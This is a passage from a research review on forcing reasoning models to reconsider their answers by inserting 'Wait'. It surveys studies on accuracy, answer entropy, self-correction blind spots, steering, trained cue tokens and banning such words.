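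Reconsideration raised accuracy more when the model was unsure, mostly because the uncertain answers were more often wrong to begin with. If we apply the same rates, 23.3% and 22.8%, to both groups, the formula predicts gains of 14.2 points for the uncertain answers and 6.7 for the others. The actual gains were 15.4 and 5.8.

The researchers' regressions give mixed evidence on whether models revise more skilfully when they are uncertain. Across all the saved versions of the 1.5B model, entropy had no significant effect on the second answer after controlling for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. In a smaller follow-up with only the final version, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy more than doubled the odds of a correct second answer, with each of three differently worded cues. For Llama 3.1-8B, higher entropy made a correct second answer slightly less likely.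 Entropy is useful for choosing which answers to reconsider even if it only predicts which ones are wrong.

Asking the model to decide whether to keep correcting works less well. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged nine responses per round and continued correcting if any, most or all of them seemed wrong, depending on the rule. Rules that required more responses to seem wrong preserved more right answers but let more wrong ones through. Under all three rules, the models broke a larger share of the initially right answers than they corrected of the initially wrong ones.

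### Spontaneous revisions and lower accuracy

Traces with a spontaneous revision are usually less accurate than traces without one. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro screened MATH-500 traces for changes of strategy. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of the traces with a change and 32.7% of those without, and DeepSeek-R1 was right in 20.4% and 54.3%. Their pooled result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.6% against 16.4%, exaggerates the gap because it includes sliding-block puzzles, where changes of strategy were common and the model solved almost nothing.

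This result and the gains from the forced second pass come from different comparisons, so they need not conflict. A model may change strategy because its first one is failing, and it might have done worse by continuing. Shifts would then be a sign of difficult problems, not the cause of the errors. When the researchers compared answers to the same problems and controlled for temperature, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 points to 8. Results from the second pass also suggest that shifts occur on harder problems. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B got 25.6% of its second answers right when the first trace contained a shift, compared with 67.1% when it did not.

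A program that triggers reconsideration on every question avoids this problem because it does so whether or not the model is having difficulty. The paired results are therefore better evidence of what reconsideration does than the spontaneous cases are, despite the missing control.

### Do longer traces make answers more random?

With constant rates, accuracy can rise or fall over repeated rounds, but it can't rise and then fall. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues found that it did rise and then fall. They repeatedly inserted "Wait" into the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 as it worked on school word problems from GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 tokens of reasoning to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980.

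The model used 385 tokens when left alone, so the whole gain of 5.1 points in the first part of this curve came after "Waits" were inserted. Wu's objection to earlier results, that the gains came from lifting an artificial limit, therefore doesn't apply here. The gain is about 67 problems, which is probably too many to be due to chance. On MATH-500 the gain was only 1.5 points, or seven or eight problems, and accuracy later fell to 78.3%, compared with 83.2% without any insertion.

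The researchers suggest that accuracy rises and then falls because each "Wait" makes the model's answers more variable. This can help at first, even without any improvement in reasoning. Similarly, a dart player who always aims too far to the left will miss every time with a steady hand. A shakier hand will sometimes hit the target by accident, but a very shaky one will scatter the darts so widely that few hit it.

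To make this precise, they represent the model's answers as a normal distribution with mean *μ*_π and standard deviation *σ*_π, and the reward as a bell curve centred on *μ*_r with width *σ*_r. The expected reward is

E[reward] = 1/√(2π(*σ*_r² + *σ*_π²)) × exp(−(*μ*_r − *μ*_π)² / (2(*σ*_r² + *σ*_π²))).

The exponential term grows as the answers spread out and more of them land near the target, which the researchers call the coverage effect. The fraction in front shrinks because more answers also land far away, which they call the dilution effect. The reward is highest when *σ*_r² + *σ*_π² equals the squared distance between the two means. If that distance is smaller than *σ*_r, more spread always lowers the reward.

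Here is what happens when *σ*_r is 1 and the model's answers are centred either 3 units from the target or exactly on it.

| Spread of answers *σ*_π | Reward, centred 3 units away | Reward, centred on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2.8 | 0.081 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

The rewards in the first column rise and then fall, like the GSM8K curve, even though the centre of the answers never moves closer to the target.

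To test whether "Wait" increases variability, the researchers sampled several final answers after each insertion and measured their entropy. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell. Larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also gave more variable answers when their traces were longer.

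This supports the idea that long forced traces destabilise answers, but the measure probably also counts different wordings of the same answer as disagreement. Accuracy on GSM8K was still above 70%. If 70% of the probability was on the right answer, an entropy of 2.79 (in natural logarithms) would require the other 30% to be spread evenly over more than a thousand wrong answers, which seems unlikely.

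The Gaussian model is a loose analogy. It places answers on a line and gives credit for near misses, whereas a maths benchmark gives no credit for 41 when the answer is 40. It also describes a single question. The language model was already right on most GSM8K questions, which resembles the last column of the table, where spread can only make results worse.

Suppose "Wait" makes a model change right and wrong answers equally often, with probability *c*. Every right answer that changes becomes wrong, so the share of right answers spoiled is *d* = *c*. A wrong answer that changes becomes right only with some probability *h*, so the share of wrong answers repaired is *r* = *ch*. Accuracy rises only if *r*/*d* is greater than the ratio of right to wrong answers. Here *r*/*d* equals *h*, which can't exceed 1, so accuracy can't rise if it is already above 50%. A model at 82.2% improves only if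 *r* is more than 4.6 times *d*. To gain 5.1 points, it had to repair about 29% of its wrong answers, and more if it spoiled any right ones.

The first few "Waits" must therefore have changed wrong answers much more often than right ones. This doesn't prove that the model found its errors by careful checking, since it may just have been less settled on its wrong answers. Undirected randomness can't produce the rise, so calling the gain an illusion goes too far. Randomness more plausibly explains the later fall.

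The curve could also have a simpler cause, which is that questions differ. Average accuracy can rise and then fall even if the model switches between right and wrong answers at constant rates on each question. The model might fix its easy mistakes after the first "Wait" or two, while each further "Wait" carries a small risk of turning a right answer wrong. Accuracy would then fall because these losses would continue after the gains ran out.

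Some errors in the version with an exact token count occur because the limit cuts the trace off. When asked to simplify √242, the model found the correct answer, 11√2, within 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the limit cut it off during another factorisation, and it answered 2. Results from that version therefore mix the effects of reconsidering and of being interrupted mid-calculation.

### One long trace or several short ones

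If long traces make answers unstable, a user may do better to spend the same number of tokens on several independent attempts and take the most common answer. Voting this way works when the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, because a single bad attempt then has little effect on the result. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K with 16,000 tokens per problem. Compared with the ordinary 385-token run, repeated "Waits" lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, while voting raised it by 10.1 points.

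Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the parallel condition, the attempts were independent and a vote decided the model's answer. In the sequential condition, each attempt received the earlier reasoning and a prompt to improve or correct it. The sequential method scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B with six attempts on AIME 2025, where the sequential method scored 76.7% and the parallel method 30.0%. That is 14 of the 30 problems, too large a difference to plausibly be chance.

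The procedure differs from forced continuation in ways that probably matter. Every step ends with an answer, and the final result is a vote across all the steps, weighted towards those in which the model was more certain. A right answer can therefore still win even if the model replaces it with a wrong one in the last step. The later steps were still better overall, since the voting rule that most strongly favoured early answers matched the best result in only 17% of cases, compared with 83% for a simple majority.

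The 4,096-token limit may also have hurt the parallel attempts. AIME problems often need more tokens than that, and an independent attempt that runs out is lost, whereas a sequential one can continue from where the last one stopped. The results fit this explanation. With six attempts, the sequential method led by 7 to 47 points on AIME 2025. On GPQA Diamond it led by only 1 to 3 points for four of the five models, though by 12 for Qwen3-235B.

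The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because extra tokens in one line of reasoning help more when the solution is incomplete. The small model in Ghosal and colleagues' test had usually finished a GSM8K problem within a few hundred tokens, so a longer trace mainly gave it chances to change a finished answer. Sharma and Chopra's models were often still working on their problems.

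### Keeping only the shortest revision

Metel and colleagues suspect that accuracy falls because, after many insertions, the model draws on a long series of earlier revisions, some repetitive and some contradictory, when it writes the next. Their method, Min-Seek, keeps only the question, the original reasoning and the shortest revision so far. After each new "Wait", the model uses these to write another revision, which replaces the stored one if it is shorter and is otherwise discarded.

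The preference for short revisions is based on an earlier finding that correct reasoning tends to be shorter than incorrect reasoning, perhaps because a model that has made a mistake writes more while trying to correct it. Discarded revisions can still have some influence because Min-Seek keeps the surviving revision's stored intermediate calculations, which the model made while an earlier revision was still in its context.

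The researchers tested two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on five benchmarks and divided each score by the model's score without insertions. Ordinary forced continuation scored highest with two insertions, at 1.069 times the baseline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.090 times for the 7-billion-parameter model. With 100 or more insertions, Min-Seek levelled off at 1.137 for the smaller model and stayed above 1.095 for the larger. It was also faster, since the model had less text to process at each step.

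Part of this stability comes from the method itself. A revision replaces the stored one only if it is the shortest yet, and this becomes rarer as revisions accumulate. If lengths varied at random, the hundredth revision would have a one in a hundred chance of being the new shortest. Most late "Waits" therefore leave the stored revision unchanged and can do little damage.

However, the rule doesn't guarantee that the revision it keeps is better than the original answer, so the improvement over the baseline still needs an explanation. Accumulated text is a plausible cause of much of the damage in ordinary forced continuation, but Min-Seek both shortens what the model reads and selects which revision to keep. Testing a version that kept a random revision, or the latest one, would help to separate these effects. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Min-Seek's advantage over two ordinary "Waits"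 was also small, and each score came from a single run.

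## Which mistakes does an inserted "Wait" repair?

An inserted "Wait" mostly repairs mistakes that the model already has the knowledge to correct. The clearest cases are slips in arithmetic or logic by models that seldom check their own work. If the model lacks a fact it needs, more reasoning usually doesn't supply it and may lead the model to abandon a correct answer. Reasoning models leave fewer correctable mistakes because they already re-check much of what they write.

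### The same mistake in two places

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench separates mistakes that a model lacks the knowledge to correct from those it has the knowledge to correct but doesn't. Each item pairs a question with a wrong answer or flawed solution. In the external condition, the wrong text is in the user's message and the model replies to it. In the internal condition, the same text is in the model's own turn and the model continues from there.

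The benchmark has three datasets:

- SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The wrong answers are off by one or pick the wrong one of two options.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems with worked solutions, into each of which GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems, with solutions in which a language model made a genuine mistake.

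Let *P*_int and *P*_ext be the shares of items on which the model reaches the right answer in the internal and external conditions. The blind spot is

*B* = 1 − *P*_int/*P*_ext,

or zero if *P*_ext is zero. On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer for 65.2% of items in the external condition and 1.9% in the internal one. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the corresponding accuracies were 97.4% and 65.5%, which gives a blind spot of 32.8%.

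### How much "Wait" recovers

Across 14 non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Appending "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table shows the models' average accuracy on each dataset, including results for two other cues.

| Condition | SCLI5 (%) | GSM8K-SC (%) | PRM800K-SC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
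| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Mistake in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Inserting "Wait" closed a larger share of the gap between the internal and external conditions on easy problems than on hard ones. On the easier SCLI5, the models did slightly better with "Wait" than when the mistake was in the user's message. On the harder PRM800K-SC, "Wait" recovered 30 of the 42 points between the two conditions.

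With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4% of the SCLI5 mistakes placed in its own turn, while Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6%. A lack of knowledge can't explain a score near zero on questions about the alphabet. Tsui also found an average blind spot of 62.8% across four models on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, so the effect is not limited to mathematics.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Several often began their continuation with their own correction marker, and QwQ-32B's first word was "Wait" on 72.5% of the GSM8K-SC items. An inserted "Wait" brought some ordinary models close to the accuracy of their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy over the three datasets rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B's rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in its reasoning mode.

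### Why models leave their own mistakes alone

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the scarcity of correction markers in ordinary chat models' training data. To test this, Tsui further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model corrected far more mistakes in mathematics even though more than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources. This suggests that it learned a general habit of correction rather than new mathematical facts.

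Part of that reduction came from a drop in external accuracy, from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC, which would shrink the blind spot even if internal accuracy stayed the same. But most of it came from the rise in internal accuracy, from 1.9% to 36.3%.

A second experiment examined the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. Tsui recorded them at the last token of each mistake, once with the mistake in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference gives a direction

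*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*_internal − *h*_external),

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and *N* is the number of items. Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes a mistake in its own turn moves its internal state towards the one it has when the mistake is the user's. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

Steering made the models correct more mistakes. When Tsui subtracted three times *d* from the activations, Llama-3.1-8B's internal accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. Moving the activations equally far in a random direction left accuracy at 1.9%, and moving them in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. The direction computed from GSM8K-SC also worked on other datasets, so it doesn't depend on the particular word problems. Moving the mistake changes both the apparent author of the text and its position in the conversation, so the experiment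 can't separate their effects.

Unlike steering, "Wait" doesn't seem to work mainly by making the mistake look like someone else's. Tsui found that it moved the activations along *d* only as much as subtracting 0.09 times *d* in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 times *d* in Qwen2.5-7B. Even subtracting *d* once raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC by only 1.5 points. Yet on PRM800K-SC, "Wait" raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 19.4% and Qwen's from 14.1% to 44.2%, more than steering achieved at any strength tested.

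"Wait" therefore seems to work through a largely separate mechanism. Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining to associate such words with the re-evaluation that follows them, but the experiment doesn't test this. It shows only that one plausible mechanism explains little of the effect at one layer of two fairly small models.

### Does changing the speaker improve the answer?

Moving a mistake out of a model's own reasoning can make the model point it out without making its final answer more accurate. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit it. They then put the same claim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the model explicitly rejected the claim more often after the move, by 23 to 93 percentage points in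 the most effective position. However, the models often worked out the right answer even when they did not mention the wrong claim, so the gain was mainly in reporting mistakes.

This doesn't explain away Tsui's blind spot, because Tsui counted final answers. Chen and colleagues' comparison also changes more than the speaker. The wrong claim appears only inside the reasoning in the baseline, but the other conditions add a second copy that draws attention to it. With only 30 items per combination, the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

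Starting the user's message with "Wait," gave no advantage over the claim alone in ten of the twelve combinations. This differs from inserting "Wait" after a mistake in the model's turn. In a user's message, "Wait, 5 × 16 = 96" could make the user seem to insist on the wrong value.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, by Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), offers a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. It uses a matrix *F*, the product of the derivatives at each step, to describe how a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows. If the spectral radius *ρ* of *F* (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, disturbances die out as *F* is applied repeatedly. According to the paper, the blind spot occurs exactly when *ρ* ≥ 1, and a cue removes it exactly when the cue's relative effect on the internal state, *κ*, exceeds (1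 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*).

These two claims conflict. When *ρ* ≥ 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word that has an effect should remove the blind spot. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is vacuous in this case, but reproduces Tsui's result for "Wait" by setting *ρ* to 0.95, where there is no blind spot to remove under its theorem. The proof also derives the opposite condition, that *κ* must be below the threshold. The paper also treats the model's own mistake as a disturbance of the internal state and an external mistake as text, although both are inserted text in Tsui's benchmark.

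The paper's reported measurements are also inconsistent. It gives an average blind spot of 64.5% over four language models, but its figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The training-data explanation has much better support.

### Planted mistakes and natural ones

Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains a mistake, so the benchmark can measure repairs but not damage to right answers. In 142 of the 286 SCLI5 items, the model only has to switch from one of two options to the other. A model that always switched after "Wait" would correct all of these, but it would also change every right answer to such questions into a wrong one. We therefore can't infer from the high scores whether "Wait" would improve accuracy on a normal mixture of right and wrong answers.

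Tsui also tested natural mistakes, which models had made and left uncorrected in their own output, by showing them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9% of 274 natural mistakes in mathematics, compared with 65.2% of the planted mistakes in GSM8K-SC. The two sets used different problems, so the planting doesn't account for the whole gap, but the gap is still a reason not to apply the benchmark's repair rates to ordinary use.

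Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to correct. A model may fail to recognise a mistake in a user's message for reasons other than missing knowledge. These results do not directly measure the effect of "Wait", since the test moved the mistakes into a user's message instead of inserting a cue.

### Missing medical knowledge

*m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested forced continuation on medical questions. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters on medical reasoning traces. Allowing longer traces improved accuracy up to about 4,000 tokens, but repeatedly inserting "Wait" helped little and sometimes made right answers wrong.

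One question required the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples lacked this fact and answered wrongly, despite writing the longest trace. The same model trained on 23,000 examples and the larger model both had the fact and answered correctly with relatively little reasoning.

Reconsidering can also do harm when the model's knowledge is wrong. Another question asked which structure would stop a girl's kidneys, fused at their lower ends, from rising to their normal position. The model first gave the right answer, the inferior mesenteric artery. When forced to continue, it recalled incorrect anatomy and changed its answer. Such examples don't show how common the problem is, but they fit the lack of improvement across the medical benchmarks.

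*MedFact* (2025) tested s1.1-32B and the 32-billion-parameter m1 model on checking Chinese medical texts for errors. Forced continuation did not improve their performance and worsened "over-criticism", in which the models invented errors in correct text. Self-Correction Bench could not have revealed this problem, because it contains no correct text.

### Recalling facts

Longer reasoning is also of limited use for recalling isolated facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to outside sources. They used "Wait" to extend the reasoning of five open models and effort or budget settings for the rest. None of the five models given "Wait" became consistently more accurate.

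On the SimpleQA benchmark, the share of questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered wrongly fell by more than 12 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. But in 88.8% of the cases where a false answer disappeared, the model had declined to answer instead of finding the right one. Declining is useful if the user prefers "I don't know" to a false answer, but it doesn't increase the number of right answers.

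Longer reasoning can also introduce mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-20b, its rate of false answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, and 95.0% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to stating the date with fair confidence, inventing details to support it. The experiment didn't insert "Wait", but it shows that extra reasoning can make a model more confident in a guess without adding any evidence.

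The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect little improvement. An arbitrary fact, such as an unfamiliar person's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. More reasoning can't add information about the fact beyond what the trained model already contains, which limits accuracy. A first answer may fall short of that limit if the model has stored the fact but failed to recall it. "Wait" could help in such cases, but the lack of consistent gains suggests that it seldom does.

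### Translation

Forcing models to keep reasoning slightly worsened their translations. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted a single "wait" when a model was about to stop reasoning. They tested eight models with two limits on reasoning length and scored the translations with four automatic measures. The insertion lowered 55 of the 64 resulting scores.

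Most of the drops were small. On the two measures in which another language model rated translations from 0 to 100, no average score changed by as much as one point. The 64 results are also not independent, because all four measures were applied to the same translations. Still, the scores fell far more often than they rose, and nothing in the results suggests that the extra reasoning was worthwhile.

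Li and colleagues suggest that continuing past the natural stopping point introduces noise and repetition. The task may also matter, because a model can often check a calculation by redoing it another way, while a translation usually has several acceptable versions and no comparable test. Reconsidering an acceptable translation may replace it with a worse one.

Asking the model to edit a finished draft worked better. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the source text and their own translation and asked them to improve it. Without reasoning, models between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters often failed to improve the translation or made it worse. With 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the same models consistently improved it. The smallest model tested gave erratic results, and the largest improved its draft even without reasoning. Once a model could reason, it gained little from being told how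 good its draft was.

Editing a draft differs from inserting "Wait" because the model receives the draft as input, is explicitly told to correct it, and can compare it with the source text. But the drafts came from models that had done no reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from allowing some reasoning, before or after the first translation.

### Most checking confirms the first answer

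Even in mathematics, reasoning models seldom correct an answer after reaching it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces from each. They used another language model to find every intermediate answer in a trace, then compared each answer with the next. The answer stayed the same in more than 90% of these comparisons, and for most models it changed from wrong to right in fewer than 2%.

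Checking after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also re-checked more often on easier problems, where there was less to correct. But stopping Qwen3-8B at its first intermediate answer, which cut token use by about 30%, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average and by 5.8 on AIME 2025.

These re-checks happened without an inserted cue, but they fit the small gains from forced continuation in strong reasoning models. A mistake that remains when such a model tries to stop has often already survived more than one check.

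Kang and colleagues also tested whether training on examples of successful correction makes models better at correcting themselves. They trained two models on sets of traces, varying the share of traces in which a wrong answer later became right from zero to 100%. The chance that a wrong intermediate answer would become right at the next attempt stayed between about 4% and 6%, and more examples of correction did not consistently raise it.

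Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that training on a few thousand reasoning traces greatly reduces the blind spot. First, Tsui started with a model that had seen little re-checking of any kind, while Kang and colleagues included re-checking in all their training sets and varied only whether it corrected a mistake or confirmed a right answer. Second, Tsui tested planted mistakes, while Kang and colleagues counted mistakes the models had made themselves. Training may teach a model to re-check its work without enabling it to find its harder mistakes.

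### When repair is likely

Inserting "Wait" is most likely to repair a mistake when the model can check its answer using the information in the question, for example by repeating a calculation or substituting a solution into the original equation. It is more likely to help a chat model that stopped after one attempt than a reasoning model that has already confirmed its answer several times. For a doubtful fact, looking it up is more promising than having the model try to recall it again.

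A mistake that the model corrects in a user's message but not in its own turn is also a good candidate for repair. In ordinary use, however, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so inserting "Wait" is best kept for high-entropy answers, where the mistakes it repairs are more likely to outweigh the correct answers it turns into wrong ones.

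## Is it the word that matters, or the extra computation?

The word and the extra computation both seem to matter, although no experiment has fully separated them. Accuracy rises more after "Wait" or "Hmm" than after "Alternatively" or an explicit instruction to critique the last step. But some reasoning models can do without such words because they also check their work in other phrasing. It is still unclear how often an inserted "Wait" changes what a model calculates rather than only making the text sound like a revision.

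### Three hypotheses

- **Doubt.** "Wait" works as an instruction to doubt what came before it. If so, words that express doubt should help more than neutral words, even when the traces are equally long. A more explicit instruction should work at least as well.
- **Computation.** Any continuation would do, because every further token gives the model another round of calculation and more room for intermediate results. If so, only the amount of extra text should matter, and "Next" should help as much as "Wait".
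- **Style.** The word changes only the tone of what follows. If so, inserting it should produce more sentences that sound like revisions but no more changed answers, and banning it should save tokens without lowering accuracy.

Both the word and the extra computation could matter, since a word might make a model reconsider its work and also make it write more. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to compare different words at the same trace length, which most studies haven't done.

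### Different words in the same place

Muennighoff and colleagues compared three words in *s1*. They blocked the end-of-thinking marker twice and appended either one of the words or nothing.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Marker blocked, nothing appended | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
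| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by a single AIME problem. The difference between appending a word and appending nothing was larger. When the end-of-thinking marker was blocked and nothing was appended, the model solved 14 fewer MATH500 problems and 5 fewer GPQA questions than when it was allowed to stop on its own. This is evidence against the idea that the extra computation is what helps, because blocking the marker forces the model to keep generating even without an added word. However, the comparison doesn't include trace lengths, so the model may have written less when it had no word to continue from.

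Ringel and colleagues ran a more precise comparison on three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, sampling each question 6 to 64 times. Besides the three words, they tried the sentence "Critique your previous step and try again" and an artificial token they had trained for the purpose. The table shows accuracy with up to three forced continuations. The standard errors are at most 0.65 points.

| Model and benchmark | No cue (%) | "Alternatively" (%) | "Hmm" (%) | "Wait" (%) | "Critique…" (%) | Trained token (%) |
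|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH500 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| Llama-8B, MATH500 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 |

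"Hmm" and "Wait" did about equally well, and both did better than "Alternatively" in every row. The explicit instruction brought almost no gain and lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score by 2 points. If the doubt hypothesis were right, this instruction should have been among the best cues, because it is the most direct request for criticism in the table.

One likely reason is that the sentence addresses the model as a user would, but appears in the model's own turn. Reasoning traces seldom contain such sentences, so the model has had little chance to learn what follows them. By contrast, "Wait, let's check everything again." did raise accuracy in *Reasoning Shift*. A cue's meaning may therefore matter less than whether the model has learned to re-check its work after that cue.

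### A trained token in place of a word

The artificial token has no spelling or dictionary meaning. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Ringel and colleagues added one new embedding to each model's vocabulary. They started with a copy of the embedding of "Wait" and adjusted it by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics questions, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. During training, the program replaced the end-of-thinking marker with the new token once per trace. Training rewarded correct answers and, separately, answers placed in the required box.

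With two forced continuations and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the trained token raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for "Wait". Accuracy also rose on multiple-choice puzzles outside mathematics, from 79.7% to 83.7% for Llama-8B. On AIME, the two Qwen models showed no clear gain, but Llama-8B improved from 35.7% to 41.3% on the 2024 problems.

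After the token, the models usually wrote something that sounded like reconsideration. In one GSM8K problem, a farmer's chickens lay 252 eggs a day, which he sells at $2 a dozen. The model assumed without basis that there were 27 chickens, multiplied by 27 and got $7,938 a week. After the token it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct answer, $294. So a cue that isn't an English word can set off a re-check. But the token started out as a copy of "Wait", and training may just have made it a stronger version of the same cue.

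The token's advantage also doesn't rule out the computation hypothesis, because the token consistently produced longer traces than the ordinary words did. Ringel and colleagues point out that accuracy was higher with the token even among outputs of similar length, but the token itself affects length, which weakens that comparison. If it makes a model write more on easy questions, more of the long outputs will be answers to easy questions, and accuracy in that group will rise even if no answer has improved.

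The measured effect of a cue can also reverse depending on how strictly the scoring treats formatting. When a program counted only answers in the required box, the trained token appeared to raise the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 80.9%, and "Wait" appeared to lower it to 62.9%. Much of the difference came from how often the model put its answer in the box, which was 83% of the time without a cue, 96% with the trained token and 77% with "Wait". When the researchers had another language model check the answers that the program couldn't read, "Wait" improved accuracy by 2 points.

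### Tokens without content

Other researchers have tested whether extra computation alone helps by using filler tokens that carry no content. Ringel and colleagues describe two such methods from 2024, one by Goyal and colleagues and one by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman. The experimenters insert the tokens at random places in the training text and later append them to the prompt, so that the model does more computation before it answers. Pfau and colleagues found that models have difficulty learning to use such tokens from ordinary supervised training.

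Extra computation doesn't automatically help a model that hasn't learned to use it. Forcing a model to continue also gives it more than blank tokens would, because the text it writes after "Wait" can contain a new calculation.

### Banning the words

If "Wait" is what makes a model check its work, banning the word should make the model perform worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, gives 17 words such low scores at every step that the model almost never picks them. The words include "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check", "verify", "again" and "maybe".

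The paper's headline result is that traces became up to 27% to 51% shorter, depending on the model family. On written mathematics problems, the reduction was between 13% and 31%. The researchers ran three models, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B, on three competition benchmarks. Accuracy rose in five of the nine cases and fell in four, with changes between −2.2 and +6.0 points. The reasoning itself was still necessary, since QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 66.7% to 40.0% when it was prompted to skip reasoning and given a lower token limit.

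Banning the words didn't stop the models from checking. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution under the ban and substituted its result into both original equations. Without the ban, it kept writing phrases such as "let me check again" and derived essentially the same algebra five times. These models apparently didn't need the words, and much of the text that followed them was redundant. This fits the style hypothesis and counts against the idea that more tokens always help.

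The ban did lower other models' accuracy. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, arguing that a model trained to imitate traces depends more on their wording. But these models had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the one they were compared with had 32 billion, so size could also explain the difference. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, lost 7 points on one benchmark while its traces became 60% shorter. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues in which suppressing such words also lowered accuracy. Kou's group tried banning "Wait" only after steps where the model had been confident, but the method failed the criteria they had set in advance.

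Banning "Wait" can't show that inserting it does nothing. A ban removes the word where the model would have generated it, and the model can still begin a check in some other way. Forced continuation adds the word where the model was about to stop and might not have checked any further.

### Accuracy without the word

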